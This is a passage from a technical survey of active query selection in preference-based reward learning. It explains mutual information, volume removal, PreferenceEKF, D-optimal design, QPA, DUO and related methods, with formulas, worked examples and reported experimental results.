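$$p(w \mid y) \propto P(y \mid w)\, p(w)$$

The resulting distribution, called the belief, rarely has a convenient formula, so the program works with a random sample from it. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, used a sample of 1,000 weight vectors.

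Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, chose queries by a rule called volume removal. Suppose the sample contains three weight vectors, each with a probability of 1/3. For one query, they give probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 that the teacher prefers σ¹. If the teacher does prefer it, multiplying gives 0.03, 0.17 and 0.30, which add up to 0.5. The answer has removed half the volume, meaning half the total probability before the program rescales it to 1. The rule looks for the query whose less effective answer removes the most:

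$$\max_x \; \min\{\bar P(x),\; 1 - \bar P(x)\}$$

Here P̄ is the average prediction over the belief. The program also designed the clips itself by searching over the actions of a simulated car. In driving simulations, it found the intended reward faster than methods that chose queries passively or didn't design their own clips.

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) proved in *Asking Easy Questions* that a pair of identical clips is always an optimal choice under this rule, even though the program learns nothing from the answer. Every weight vector predicts 0.5 for such a pair, so either answer halves all the probabilities. This removes half the volume, the most the rule can achieve, but rescaling then restores the original belief. Bıyık and colleagues conclude that volume removal worked in earlier experiments only because the search tended to stop at other, locally optimal queries.

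Nearly identical clips cause the same problem. If a robot might carry a plate at any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second, comparing 4.9 with 5.1 splits the range in half, but nobody could see the difference. With two possible answers, the volume removed depends only on the average prediction. Volume removal therefore ranks queries in the same order as the entropy of the average prediction, and favours near-ties just as much.

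### Mutual information

Bıyık and colleagues replaced volume removal with mutual information, which is the expected fall in the entropy of the belief:

$$I(w; y) = H(w) - \mathbb{E}_y\left[H(w \mid y)\right]$$

With logarithms to base 2, entropy is in bits, and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. Using this formula directly would mean updating the belief for both possible answers to every candidate query. Bayes' rule provides a shortcut, because it implies that

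$$\frac{p(w \mid y)}{p(w)} = \frac{P(y \mid w)}{P(y)}$$

Mutual information is the average logarithm of the ratio on the left, so it is also the average logarithm of the ratio on the right. For a sample of M weight vectors with predictions P₁ to P_M, this average works out as

$$I = H(\bar P) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} H(P_i)$$

The first term is the entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures the total uncertainty about the answer. The second is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures the uncertainty that would remain even if the teacher's weights were known. A query scores well when the candidate reward functions make confident but conflicting predictions. The three pairs below come from the comparison of entropy with disagreement.

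| Pair | Predictions | Volume removed | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| B | 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 bit | 0.65 bits | 0.35 bits |
| C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

For pair B, the individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65. Subtracting this from the 1 bit of entropy in the averaged prediction gives an expected information gain of 0.35 bits. Updating the belief gives the same result. The three weight vectors start out equally likely, with an entropy of 1.58 bits. After either answer, their probabilities are 0.07, 0.33 and 0.60 in some order, and the entropy falls by 0.35 bits to 1.23.

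Choosing by disagreement also selects B, but the two measures can rank queries differently. The predictions 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 have the same standard deviation as 0.79, 0.89 and 0.99, but the first set has a mutual information of 0.02 bits and the second 0.06 bits. The answer to the second query depends less on chance, so its label gives more information about which reward function is right.

Bıyık and colleagues compared mutual information with volume removal on four simulated systems, including a car, a robot that tosses objects into baskets and a Fetch robot that reaches around obstacles. A program answered the queries, using each of 100 random weight vectors in turn. Mutual information recovered the weights faster on all four systems.

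They then recruited 15 people for the car and the tossing robot and 12 for a physical Fetch robot. Each person answered 15 queries from each rule in a random order. People found the mutual-information queries easier on all three tasks. On the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour those queries produced. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) reports the same advantage, but it uses the same environments and study design, so it adds little independent support.

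These studies provide good evidence against volume removal, but weaker evidence for choosing queries actively rather than at random. Simulated teachers made only slightly fewer mistakes on mutual-information queries than on random ones.

Mutual information also provides a stopping rule. The program subtracts a penalty from each query's expected information and stops when the result is negative for every query. Bıyık and colleagues proved that stopping there is optimal, because the information from further queries can only overlap with what the program already has. The penalty is hard to set, since somebody has to decide how many bits a few seconds of the teacher's time are worth. In their simulations, Bıyık and colleagues tuned it on 100 artificial users.

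### Batches and Gaussian processes

A program that chooses one query at a time must resample the belief and search again after every answer. Participants in an earlier experiment of this kind complained about the wait. Choosing several queries at once saves time and lets several teachers work in parallel, but the program must then avoid filling the batch with near-identical queries.

Bıyık and Sadigh tried four ways of choosing 10 queries from 500,000 candidates. The simplest took the 10 with the highest scores. The other three first narrowed the candidates to the 200 with the highest scores, then chose a varied batch from them. Two of these grouped similar queries into clusters and took one from each cluster, and one of the two used only queries on the outer boundary of the set. The fourth method repeatedly found the two most similar queries and dropped the less informative one. It always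 keeps the best single query, so a batch is never less useful than that query alone. Their convergence guarantee relies on this and assumes that the other nine queries contribute nothing.

In *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) got better results with a determinantal point process, a probability distribution over sets in which a set's probability is proportional to the determinant of a matrix of its members' scores and similarities. For two queries with given scores, the determinant is proportional to 1 − s², where s is their similarity. This factor is 1 for unrelated queries, 0.19 at a similarity of 0.9 and 0 for exact copies.

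Linear rewards require someone to choose features that capture everything the teacher cares about and that combine by addition. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) relaxed the need for addition by modelling the reward with a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs. It can represent a preference for a moderate speed, for example, which a single weight on speed cannot. Its uncertainty is greatest for behaviour unlike anything the teacher has compared. Refitting it after every label takes a lot of computation, and somebody still has to supply the features.

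### PreferenceEKF: a belief over neural networks

A neural network can learn its own features, but it has far too many weights for the same treatment. A small reward network with 17 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units has 5,377 weights. Even a Gaussian, the simplest useful belief about those weights, needs a covariance matrix to record how their uncertainties are related. That matrix has 29 million entries for this network and 10 billion for one with 100,000 weights.

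*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents PreferenceEKF, a method that restricts the belief to a small set of directions in which the weights can move.

1. The program trains one reward network on 8 labelled pairs for 420 steps. It discards the first 20 versions of the weights and keeps every second one after that, for a total of 200.
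2. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of finding the main directions of variation in data, turns these versions into a matrix A with 200 columns. The program can now describe a reward network by a list z of 200 numbers, with weights θ = Az + θ\*, where θ\* is the final version from step 1.
3. The belief starts as a Gaussian over z, with a mean of zero. Its covariance matrix has only 40,000 entries.
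4. The program draws 100 values of z, converts them into 100 reward networks, and uses their predictions to find the query with the highest mutual information in a pool of 150,000 pairs.
5. The teacher answers, and an extended Kalman filter updates the belief. Steps 4 and 5 repeat for 60 labels.

A Kalman filter revises a Gaussian belief each time a noisy measurement arrives. The extended version handles curved relationships, such as the preference predictor, by replacing them with a straight line near the current estimate. Let ŷ be the predicted probability of the preferred answer, H its gradient with respect to z, and V the assumed noise in the labels. With a current mean μ and covariance Σ, the update is

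$$K = \Sigma H^\top (H \Sigma H^\top + V)^{-1}$$

$$\mu \leftarrow \mu + K(y - \hat y), \qquad \Sigma \leftarrow \Sigma - K H \Sigma$$

Suppose z is a single number with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.07, V is also 0.07, and the prediction for a pair is 0.5 with a gradient of 1. Then K is 0.5. If the teacher prefers the first segment, the mean rises to 0.25 and the variance falls to 0.035. For a pair of nearly identical segments with a gradient of 0.1, the mean rises only to 0.05 and the variance stays above 0.069.

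Each update uses only the latest label, because the belief already summarises the earlier ones. The other methods in the comparison retrained on all the labels at each update. Training took 12 minutes on average with PreferenceEKF, about five times as long with an ensemble of five networks, and 13 hours with last-layer Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which samples many possible values for the network's final layer. The comparison also included dropout, which switches off random units to produce varied predictions, and the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian around the trained weights.

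Zhou and Biyik tested all five on 12 sets of recorded behaviour from D4RL, a benchmark for learning from existing data. The sets cover simulated walking robots, a robot hand that twirls a pen, and mazes. A program labelled the pairs, and 5% to 15% of its labels were wrong. The score measures how well the reward model predicted labels for 3,000 other pairs throughout training, and each result is an average of 12 runs.

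| Method | Gain from mutual information over random queries | PreferenceEKF's lead when both use mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0.01 (p = 0.077) | – |
| Ensemble | 0.12 (p < 0.001) | 0.05 (p < 0.001) |
| Dropout | −0.02 (p = 0.825) | 0.25 (p < 0.001) |
| Laplace | 0.04 (p = 0.011) | 0.21 (p < 0.001) |
| Last-layer MCMC | 0.03 (p < 0.001) | 0.01 (p = 0.064) |

PreferenceEKF learned more from its labels than most of the other methods, but almost none of its advantage came from choosing the queries. With random queries it would still be about 0.04 ahead of the ensemble that used mutual information, and when Zhou and Biyik chose queries by disagreement or entropy, it did no better than with random ones. The ensemble gained the most from careful selection, which suggests that good queries matter more when the learner makes poor use of them.

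PreferenceEKF doesn't strictly need the 8 starting labels. It still outperformed the other methods when the program used random directions in place of those from step 2. With camera images, which are harder, the program first had to adapt a pre-trained image network using 150 labels, and PreferenceEKF only equalled an ensemble.

### D-optimal design

When rewards are linear, a program can also choose informative queries without predicting any answers. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, borrow D-optimal design from the statistics of planning experiments. The program keeps a matrix V that records which feature differences the teacher has already judged:

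$$V = \lambda I + \sum_{k} x_k x_k^\top$$

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant, and each x is the feature difference for one labelled pair. The true weights probably lie within an ellipsoid around the current estimate, whose volume shrinks as the determinant of V grows. D-optimal design therefore picks the queries that maximise this determinant.

Suppose the features are speed and height, λ is 1, and the teacher has compared one pair of clips that differ by 2 units in speed only. The determinant of V is then 5. A second pair with the same difference would raise it to 9, while a pair that differs by 2 units in height only would raise it to 25. The program can therefore avoid near-copies within a batch before it receives any of the teacher's answers to that batch.

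The criterion is closely related to mutual information. If the teacher gave numerical scores with constant random error, maximising the criterion would be the same as maximising mutual information. With preferences, the two match only approximately, because the program may already be able to predict the teacher's answer even when the difference in features is large.

The full algorithm also decides which behaviour to collect. Searching for the most informative policies directly is intractable, so Schlaginhaufen and colleagues add randomness to the reward:

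1. The program draws reward weights at random around the current estimate, with more variation in directions that the labels have not settled.
2. It trains a policy on these weights and pairs a trajectory from this policy with one from a policy trained on the estimate itself. It stores the pair without asking about it.
3. These steps repeat until the stored pairs would, if labelled, multiply the determinant by a set factor. In the experiments the factor was 2.
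4. The program picks the stored pair that raises the determinant most, then the next, and so on. It stops when the determinant is as high as labelling every stored pair once would make it, or when it has picked as many queries as there are stored pairs.
5. The teacher answers the whole batch, and the program re-estimates the weights.

Schlaginhaufen and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, which is the total shortfall of the policies' returns from the best possible return over T rounds. Leaving out logarithmic factors, the bound is proportional to

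$$\sqrt{\kappa\, d^3\, T}$$

where d is the number of features. The average shortfall per round therefore tends to zero. The number of feedback sessions grows only with the logarithm of T. With a factor of 2, doubling the number of rounds adds at most about d sessions.

The constant κ is larger when the most predictable comparison gives less information. It is 4 if the teacher is equally likely to prefer either option in every pair, but about 150 if the difference in total reward can reach 5. The proof also assumes that the reward is exactly linear in known features, that the teacher answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, and that a reinforcement learning algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy for any reward. Standard algorithms such as PPO are not guaranteed to do this on a complicated robot. The theorem also does not guarantee fewer labels, because in the worst case any method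 with regret of this order needs a number of labels proportional to T.

The experiments use a single easy task, balancing a pole on a cart. A program gave at most 150 labels per run, and each version of the algorithm had ten runs. All versions performed nearly as well as training on the true reward, and the one with D-optimal design needed far fewer labels than those that asked about every pair. But Schlaginhaufen and colleagues did not test a random selection of the same size, which might also have been enough on such a simple task.

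### When the expected information is wrong

All these calculations rely on a model of how the teacher answers. Suppose half the belief gives σ¹ a 99% chance of being preferred and the other half gives it 1%. The query then appears to provide 0.92 bits of information, but if the teacher answers at random one time in five, it provides only 0.51 bits. The program would also update too strongly on the answer, shifting the odds between the two halves by a factor of 99 when the correct factor is about 8.

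The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the difficulty of a comparison depends only on the gap in reward. But people may struggle to compare clips that differ in many ways, even when one is much better overall. Bıyık and colleagues suggest adding a term that favours pairs differing mainly in one feature.

This weakness has appeared with real teachers. When Zhou and Biyik used labels that other researchers had crowd-sourced, all five methods predicted the labels poorly, and none did better with queries chosen by mutual information than with random ones. They suggest this is probably because the annotators wanted different things, while a Gaussian belief has a single peak and suits a single teacher.

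A belief can also become too narrow. If a teacher cares about noise but the features cover only speed and height, more labels will still concentrate the belief on one set of weights. The expected information then falls towards zero, and the program stops requesting labels while its reward is still wrong. PreferenceEKF has a similar problem when the correct reward function lies outside its 200 directions. Its probabilities were well calibrated on the one task where Zhou and Biyik checked them in detail, but the method was sensitive to its noise settings. Some settings made the predictions improve for a few queries and then get worse, while others almost prevented learning. Tuning these settings takes extra labels, which a scripted teacher can generate automatically but a person would have to provide by hand.

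Knowing more about the reward doesn't always improve the agent. A query about which of two falls is worse could yield almost a full bit of information without changing how the agent walks. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the five methods differed clearly in how well they predicted labels, but policies trained on their rewards performed about equally well. These policies all came close to the performance of policies trained on the true reward, so better predictions could have improved behaviour only slightly on these tasks.

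## Choosing pairs that matter to the current policy

An accurate reward model is only a means to good behaviour. A query's expected value of information is how much the teacher's answer would improve the agent's policy on average. Ranking queries by this value often gives a different order from ranking them by how much they reveal about the reward.

### What an answer is worth

Let D be the labels so far, π_D the policy the agent would learn from them, and J(π) the return of a policy under the teacher's true reward. For a query q with answer y, the expected value of information is

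$$\text{EVOI}(q) = \mathbb{E}\left[J(\pi_{D \cup (q,y)}) - J(\pi_D)\right]$$

The average runs over the answers the teacher might give and the reward functions the teacher might have in mind.

Suppose a four-legged robot can trot or gallop. There is a 60% chance that trotting is worth 10 and galloping 6, and a 40% chance that it is the other way round. Without more labels the robot should trot, for an expected return of 8.4. If a reliable teacher compares the two gaits, the robot can always choose the better one and get 10, so the query is worth 1.6. Asking which of two falls is worse has no value, because the robot will avoid both whatever the answer. But if both answers are equally likely, that query provides 1 bit of information, while the query about gaits provides 0.97 bits, so a rule based on mutual information would select the query about falls.

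The exact calculation is intractable because it requires retraining the agent for every possible answer. Choosing one query from a pool of 100 pairs, each with two possible answers, would take 200 training runs, and a batch of ten queries has 1,024 possible sets of answers.

Looking only one query ahead can also mislead. If the teacher in the example is right only 60% of the time, a single comparison of the gaits has no value, because trotting remains at least as good a choice after either answer. But two comparisons together have a value of 0.19, because two answers in favour of galloping would change the decision.

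Researchers have therefore looked for substitutes. Agnihotri and Jain (2025), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, keep a belief over both the reward and the environment's responses, and choose comparisons that help identify the best policy. They prove a bound on the final policy's expected shortfall. An earlier rule from Lindner and colleagues measures how much an answer would reveal about the optimal policy, but it requires a lot of computation. Asking about behaviour that the current policy is likely to produce takes less computation.

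### Query-policy misalignment

Hu, Li and colleagues (2023) argue for this approach in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They noticed that PEBBLE's queries often concern behaviour the agent has already abandoned, and they suggest that this is why elaborate selection rules often do little better than random choice.

Suppose an agent has to cross a 5 × 5 grid from the bottom-left square to the bottom-right. Early in training it wandered over the whole grid, but now it stays in the bottom row, where it wastes time on the middle square because the reward model overrates that square. The predicted reward is wrong by 0.4 on every square, and enough labels remain to correct one row.

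| Row the labels correct | Average error over the grid | Average error on the bottom row |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Top | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| Bottom | 0.32 | 0 |

Both sets of labels improve the reward model equally over the whole grid. But corrections to the top row don't change the policy unless they make that row look attractive enough to visit. A disagreement rule may still choose the top row, because the networks have had few labels about it to train on.

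Hu and colleagues support the argument with a bound on the error in the critic's estimates. Let ε be the average reward error over the states and actions that the current policy visits, and α the average error the critic adds when it estimates values from the learned rewards. Then

$$\lVert Q^{\pi}_{\text{true}} - \hat Q \rVert_{d^\pi} \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha$$

where the left-hand side is the critic's average error over the same states and actions. At γ = 0.99, an average reward error of 0.01 could distort the values by as much as 1. Errors elsewhere don't appear in the bound. However, the bound concerns only how well the agent can evaluate its current policy. If the top row of the grid contains a shortcut, perfect rewards on the bottom row will not reveal it.

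In a small test, Hu and colleagues gave PEBBLE eight labels, one per session, to learn to move a point across a square. Both random and disagreement-based selection mostly chose segments from places the current policy no longer visited. Choosing recent segments led to much faster learning. On Walker and Cheetah, they found that the actions in PEBBLE's queries had low probability under the current policy. Switching to recent segments raised both this probability and the agent's return.

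### QPA: asking about recent behaviour

Their method, QPA, changes about 20 lines of the standard PEBBLE code.

1. The program draws queries at random from the most recent trajectories only, usually the last 10. The standard code uses the last 100.
2. The teacher answers, and a single reward network trains on the labels. Each labelled pair also supplies 20 shorter pairs with the same label.
3. The program relabels the replay buffer. When the critic trains, half of each batch comes from the recent trajectories and half from the whole buffer. After the last label, the critic returns to ordinary sampling.

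On Walker, ten trajectories cover 10,000 steps, while feedback sessions are 20,000 steps apart, so every query uses behaviour recorded since the last session. The mixed batches in step 3 make the critic accurate in the same region as the reward model.

With a scripted teacher and five runs per setting, QPA beat PEBBLE, which selected its queries by disagreement, on all nine tasks. The figures below are average returns for the walking robots and success rates for the robot arm.

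| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | QPA | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, walking | 60 | 205 | 672 | 949 |
| Walker, walking | 150 | 571 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah | 100 | 521 | 653 | 812 |
| Quadruped, running | 600 | 167 | 404 | 660 |
| Quadruped, running | 1,000 | 410 | 496 | 660 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 467 | 503 |
| Drawer Open | 3,000 | 58% | 65% | 92% |
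| Door Open | 3,000 | 80% | 84% | 100% |

On Walker, QPA did better with 60 labels than PEBBLE did with 150. The gains on the robot arm are too small to be convincing, because the standard deviation for Drawer Open was over 40 percentage points with both methods.

The results in the table also combine the effect of query selection with those of the other two changes. When Hu and colleagues added the changes to PEBBLE one at a time, recent queries helped alone, but the best results also needed the mixed batches. The shorter pairs usually helped. In another test, they drew 20% or 50% of the queries from the whole buffer and the rest from recent trajectories. Performance on the locomotion tasks fell, so occasionally finding something useful in old experience did not justify the labels used to find it.

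QPA also learned faster than PEBBLE on Cheetah with 100 labels from two people, who were the researchers themselves. The agent trained on these human labels ran more naturally than an agent trained on labels computed from forward speed, and the speed-trained agent sometimes rolled over. The speed formula ranked a robot sliding on its back above one standing still, but the people did not.

### DUO: relevant, uncertain and varied queries

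A trajectory's age is only a rough guide to its relevance. The agent may still behave as it did 50 episodes ago, while a recent episode may contain an accident it is unlikely to repeat. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, measure relevance directly by how probable a trajectory's actions are under the current policy:

$$O(\tau) = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

The program subtracts the buffer's average score from each trajectory's score, divides by the standard deviation, and sets negative results to zero. It then draws trajectories with probability proportional to the result. If four trajectories score −100, −120, −280 and −300, the average is −200. The program draws the first 56% of the time and the second 44%, and never draws the other two. The score leaves out the probability of the environment's transitions, which the program doesn't know, but this matters little in a nearly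 deterministic simulator.

DUO cuts these trajectories into segments, pairs them at random, and then narrows down the pairs in two further stages. It discards any pair for which all three reward networks predict the same winner, then ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predictions. Ranking by this gap suits a small ensemble, but the first filter is crude with only three networks.

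The last stage removes near-duplicate pairs. DUO describes each pair by the difference in predicted reward at each timestep, groups similar pairs by k-means clustering, and selects the pair nearest the centre of each group for labelling. For 50-step segments, this description has 50 numbers, far fewer than the raw states that B-Pref's coverage rule compares. Using predicted rewards also groups clips that look different but are equally bad. But if the reward model's predictions do not yet depend on some feature, this stage will treat pairs that differ only in that feature as duplicates.

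Feng and colleagues compared DUO with five other methods, including PEBBLE and QPA, on seven tasks with five runs each. The budgets ranged from 200 labels on Walker and Cheetah to 10,000 on Sweep Into. DUO did best on five tasks and came slightly behind QPA on Cheetah. On Door Open, it reached about the same final success rate as the others with only about 2,760 labels, while they used almost their full budgets of at least 4,000. Removing any of DUO's three stages made the results worse.

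Some of this advantage comes from timing. The number of groups varies, so DUO often uses fewer queries per session and spreads its budget over more of the training run. When Feng and colleagues gave the other methods a similarly long query schedule on Quadruped, all of them improved, though DUO still performed best. The B-Pref test that found little effect of timing varied only the size of the early sessions.

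DUO was slightly worse than QPA on Quadruped when the scripted teacher made random mistakes. In a trial with one person who knew the task, the quadruped waved a hind leg in all ten attempts after training on 150 labels. With PEBBLE and the same number of labels, it could hardly stand. But each method was trained only once, and Lee and colleagues had taught a similar movement with PEBBLE using 200 labels.

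### PoLiCER: when to reset the reward model

Heo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Likelihood-Based Query Sampling and Critic-Exploited Reset for Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also choose queries by their likelihood under the current policy. Because the resulting labels all concern current behaviour, they give very local guidance, and the reward model tends to overfit the earliest ones. The agent then overestimates the value of its actions. Their method, PoLiCER, addresses this side effect.

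Suppose the first 50 labels on Walker all compare ways of getting up from the floor. The reward model may learn that any raised torso is good, and continue training from those weights in every later session. When the robot starts to lean forward and lunge, the model predicts high rewards for movements that no label covers. The critic adds up these predictions over about a hundred future steps, so modest reward errors add up to a large error in the value. Training then pushes the policy toward the actions with the most overestimated values.

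PoLiCER responds by resetting the reward model and the Q-function trained on its rewards. It uses the Q-function's outputs, rather than a fixed schedule, to decide when to reset. Resetting both together makes sense because the old Q-function would keep its inflated values for some time even with a new reward model, and a new Q-function trained on the old rewards would learn the same values again.

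A selective reset should also be safer than resetting at every session. Heo and colleagues report that PoLiCER consistently outperformed existing methods on a range of locomotion and manipulation tasks. Its reset also qualifies the case for QPA, because it is based on the premise that a narrow set of labels can itself cause error.

### Changing what the agent collects

No selection rule can find a useful pair if the agent has never behaved usefully. Novelty-driven exploration fills the buffer before the first label, and several methods continue to guide exploration after labelling begins. RUNE (Liang and colleagues) rewards the agent for reaching states where the reward networks disagree, while Ni and colleagues direct exploration towards behaviour that people already prefer.

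Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, argue that one agent is not enough, because a policy trained on the current reward model keeps producing similar clips. They train three policies. One of them, the anchor, maximises the learned reward alone. Each of the others, numbered i, maximises

$$\hat r(s,a) + \lambda \log q(i \mid s)$$

where q is a network that guesses which policy produced a state. If it can only guess at random among the three, the logarithm is −1.10, and if it is 95% sure of the right answer, the logarithm is −0.05. With λ = 0.25, being recognisable is therefore worth about 0.26 per step. A policy receives this bonus only while its predicted return is at least 90% of the anchor's, which stops it from being different merely by falling over. After each feedback session the other policies start again from the anchor's weights, and the bonus is switched off for a while so that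 they can adapt to the new reward. The teacher compares clips from different policies.

In a navigation task with 20 labels, QPA stayed in a region that its first four labels had favoured, while PB² got out and reached the goal. QPA's failure is the shortcut problem from the grid example. In a maze task, however, PB² had the lowest average return with 8 labels and the highest with 20, and the standard deviations over five runs were large.

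On the walking robots, PB² and QPA performed about equally when the scripted teacher made no errors. When the teacher answered at random whenever two segments' returns differed by less than 10%, PB² reached about 750 on Walker and QPA about 400. Clips from different policies are easier to tell apart, so fewer of the answers PB² received were random. Driss and colleagues also tried giving each policy its own reward network from an ensemble, without the bonus. The policies behaved alike, and the results matched QPA's. This suggests that ordinary ensembles retain too little disagreement to drive exploration by themselves, which is a problem for RUNE.

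In *UBP2*, the agent plans its exploration with its learned model of the environment. It imagines sequences of H steps and scores each one by

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\left(\hat r_t + \lambda_r\sigma^r_t + \lambda_d\sigma^d_t\right) + \gamma^H\left(\hat Q_H + \lambda_q\sigma^q_H\right)$$

The σ terms measure how uncertain the agent is about the reward (r), the environment's response (d) and the value of the final state (q). A sequence with a predicted return of 4 and uncertainty bonuses of 2 scores higher than one with a predicted return of 5 and no bonus. The agent takes the first action of the best sequence, then plans again. The program adjusts the weights λ during training. For queries, it favours pairs with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about that reward. Once the labels run out, the agent stops planning and follows its learned policy.

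The results below are success rates on ten Meta-World tasks, averaged over a million steps of training, so they reward fast learning.

| Version | Average success |
|---|---|
| Full UBP2 | 76.1% |
| Without the bonus for reward uncertainty | 75.5% |
| Without the bonus for value uncertainty | 74.3% |
| Without the bonus for uncertainty about the environment | 69.8% |
| Without its query rule | 69.3% |
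| Without any of these | 62.6% |
| RUNE | 60.8% |

Uncertainty about the reward, which RUNE relies on, contributed almost nothing once the other parts were in place. Uncertainty about the effects of actions mattered more, as one would expect when the hard part is getting the arm to the handle. These ablations used only five runs per task, so differences of a point or two mean little.

UBP2's query rule ranks pairs from the whole buffer, but it favours high predicted reward, which already excludes most old failures. It therefore conflicts less with Hu and colleagues than ranking the whole buffer would suggest.

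### OPRIDE: choosing from a fixed dataset

Sometimes the agent has only a set of old recordings and cannot collect new ones. There is then no recent behaviour to ask about, but some recordings still matter more than others to the policy the agent will eventually learn. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) identifies them from disagreement between value estimates.

1. The program trains several reward networks on different samples of the labels.
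2. It trains a value function for each one, using a method that learns from recordings alone.
3. It asks about the two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, for which some pair of value functions, i and j, gives the largest

$$\left|\left(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2)\right)\right|$$

4. After each answer, it updates the reward networks and value functions and chooses again.

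Suppose one value function gives two trajectories 8 and 5, and another gives them 4 and 7. The functions rank the trajectories in opposite orders. Their values differ by 4 on the first trajectory and by −2 on the second, so the score is |4 − (−2)| = 6. If the second function gave 6 and 3, the score would be zero. The functions would still give each trajectory different values, but both would put the first ahead by 3, so the teacher's answer would not favour either function.

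Values suit this purpose better than rewards because they reflect what happens afterwards. Two reward functions may assign different rewards to many states and still lead to the same plan. OPRIDE does not use labels to resolve such differences. Yang and colleagues prove guarantees for a related procedure that compares only policies that could still be optimal given the labels so far.

OPRIDE reports strong results on Meta-World with as few as ten queries. These results don't come from query selection alone, because OPRIDE also lowers the discount factor where value estimates vary most, to avoid inflated values when training the final policy. It needs far more computation per label than QPA, and it can only choose among behaviours already recorded.

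### Recent or broad experience

Recent pairs help the agent improve what it is doing now, but it can learn from a broader range of pairs that it should be doing something else. Hu and colleagues tested this balance by drawing pairs from a buffer of the last 5, 10 or 50 trajectories. On the running quadruped, keeping 50 brought no improvement, which they attribute to too much outdated behaviour. Very small buffers did not always help either, probably because the pairs in them were too similar. On the robot arm, they kept 30 or 60 trajectories.

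Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025) suggest a compromise in *Improving Reward Models with Proximal Policy Exploration for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent explores rarely visited behaviour close to the current policy, and the program mixes queries about familiar behaviour with queries about unfamiliar behaviour. This improved on existing methods, whereas mixing in queries from the whole buffer made QPA worse. This may be because the agent could soon adopt unfamiliar behaviour close to its current policy, but not most of the behaviour in an old buffer.

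If the queries are too broad, the teacher keeps seeing mistakes the agent no longer makes. The queried actions have low probability under the current policy, as they did with PEBBLE. The reward model also gets better at predicting labels for pairs from the whole buffer, but not for pairs from the latest episodes, and the agent's behaviour doesn't improve.

If the queries are too narrow, the clips look alike and the teacher often answers "equal" or guesses. The predicted return may keep rising while the teacher sees no progress. PoLiCER's reset is meant to correct this overestimation. Another sign is that separate training runs settle on different behaviours, some clearly worse than others, and further labels don't change them. In that case the remedy is to change what the agent collects, since every recent pair will show similar behaviour.

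## Collecting answers that people can give reliably

When Hejna and Sadigh replaced their scripted teacher with people, the two clips in the pairs with the highest disagreement often looked identical, because they differed only in small changes to the robot's joint positions.

Guesses use up the label budget while providing little information. If both answers to a query are equally likely, an answer that is always right provides 1 bit of information about which segment is better. An answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 75% of the time provides only 0.19. A teacher who is right 75% of the time therefore has to answer about five queries to provide as much information as one perfect label.

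### The few-shot method with human teachers

Hejna and Sadigh added a button for skipping a query, though a skip still counted towards the budget. On the two Meta-World tasks, they drew the first half of the queries uniformly at random. They also let the agent train longer between feedback sessions, for 10,000 steps on Meta-World instead of 5,000.

One person, who knew both the method and the benchmarks, trained four policies in parallel on each task, two with the few-shot method and two with PEBBLE. In Point Mass, the agent has to move a point to a hidden goal, and in Reacher, it has to move the tip of an arm to a hidden goal.

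| Task | Queries per policy | Queries per session | Total time for four policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Mass | 36 | 6 | 22 minutes |
| Reacher | 48 | 8 | 28 minutes |
| Window Close | 64 | 8 | 45 minutes |
| Door Close | 100 | 10 | 1 hour |

These times average 9 to 11 seconds per query, but they include waiting for the agents to train. Christiano's contractors typically answered in 3 to 5 seconds.

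On the Meta-World tasks, the person skipped fewer of the few-shot method's queries than PEBBLE's, and agreed with the true reward more often when answering them. Near the end of training on Window Close, one few-shot query showed a closed window next to an open one, while PEBBLE's query showed two arm positions that were hard to tell apart. The meta-learned reward had encouraged the agent to handle objects, so its clips differed in ways a person could see. Good starting weights can therefore make labels more accurate and reduce the number needed.

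Four people, all familiar with robot learning, then trained one Reacher policy with each method, giving 48 answers per policy. The few-shot policy did better for all four. Its performance held up well when at least 75% of a person's answers matched the true reward, and declined below that. This threshold is only a rough guide because it comes from four people.

### B-Pref's simulated teachers

For *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues wrote scripted teachers with human faults. Each teacher chooses between two segments of H steps with probability

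$$P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^1_t, a^1_t)\right)}{\sum_{i \in \{0,1\}} \exp\left(\beta \sum_t \gamma^{H-t}\, r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}$$

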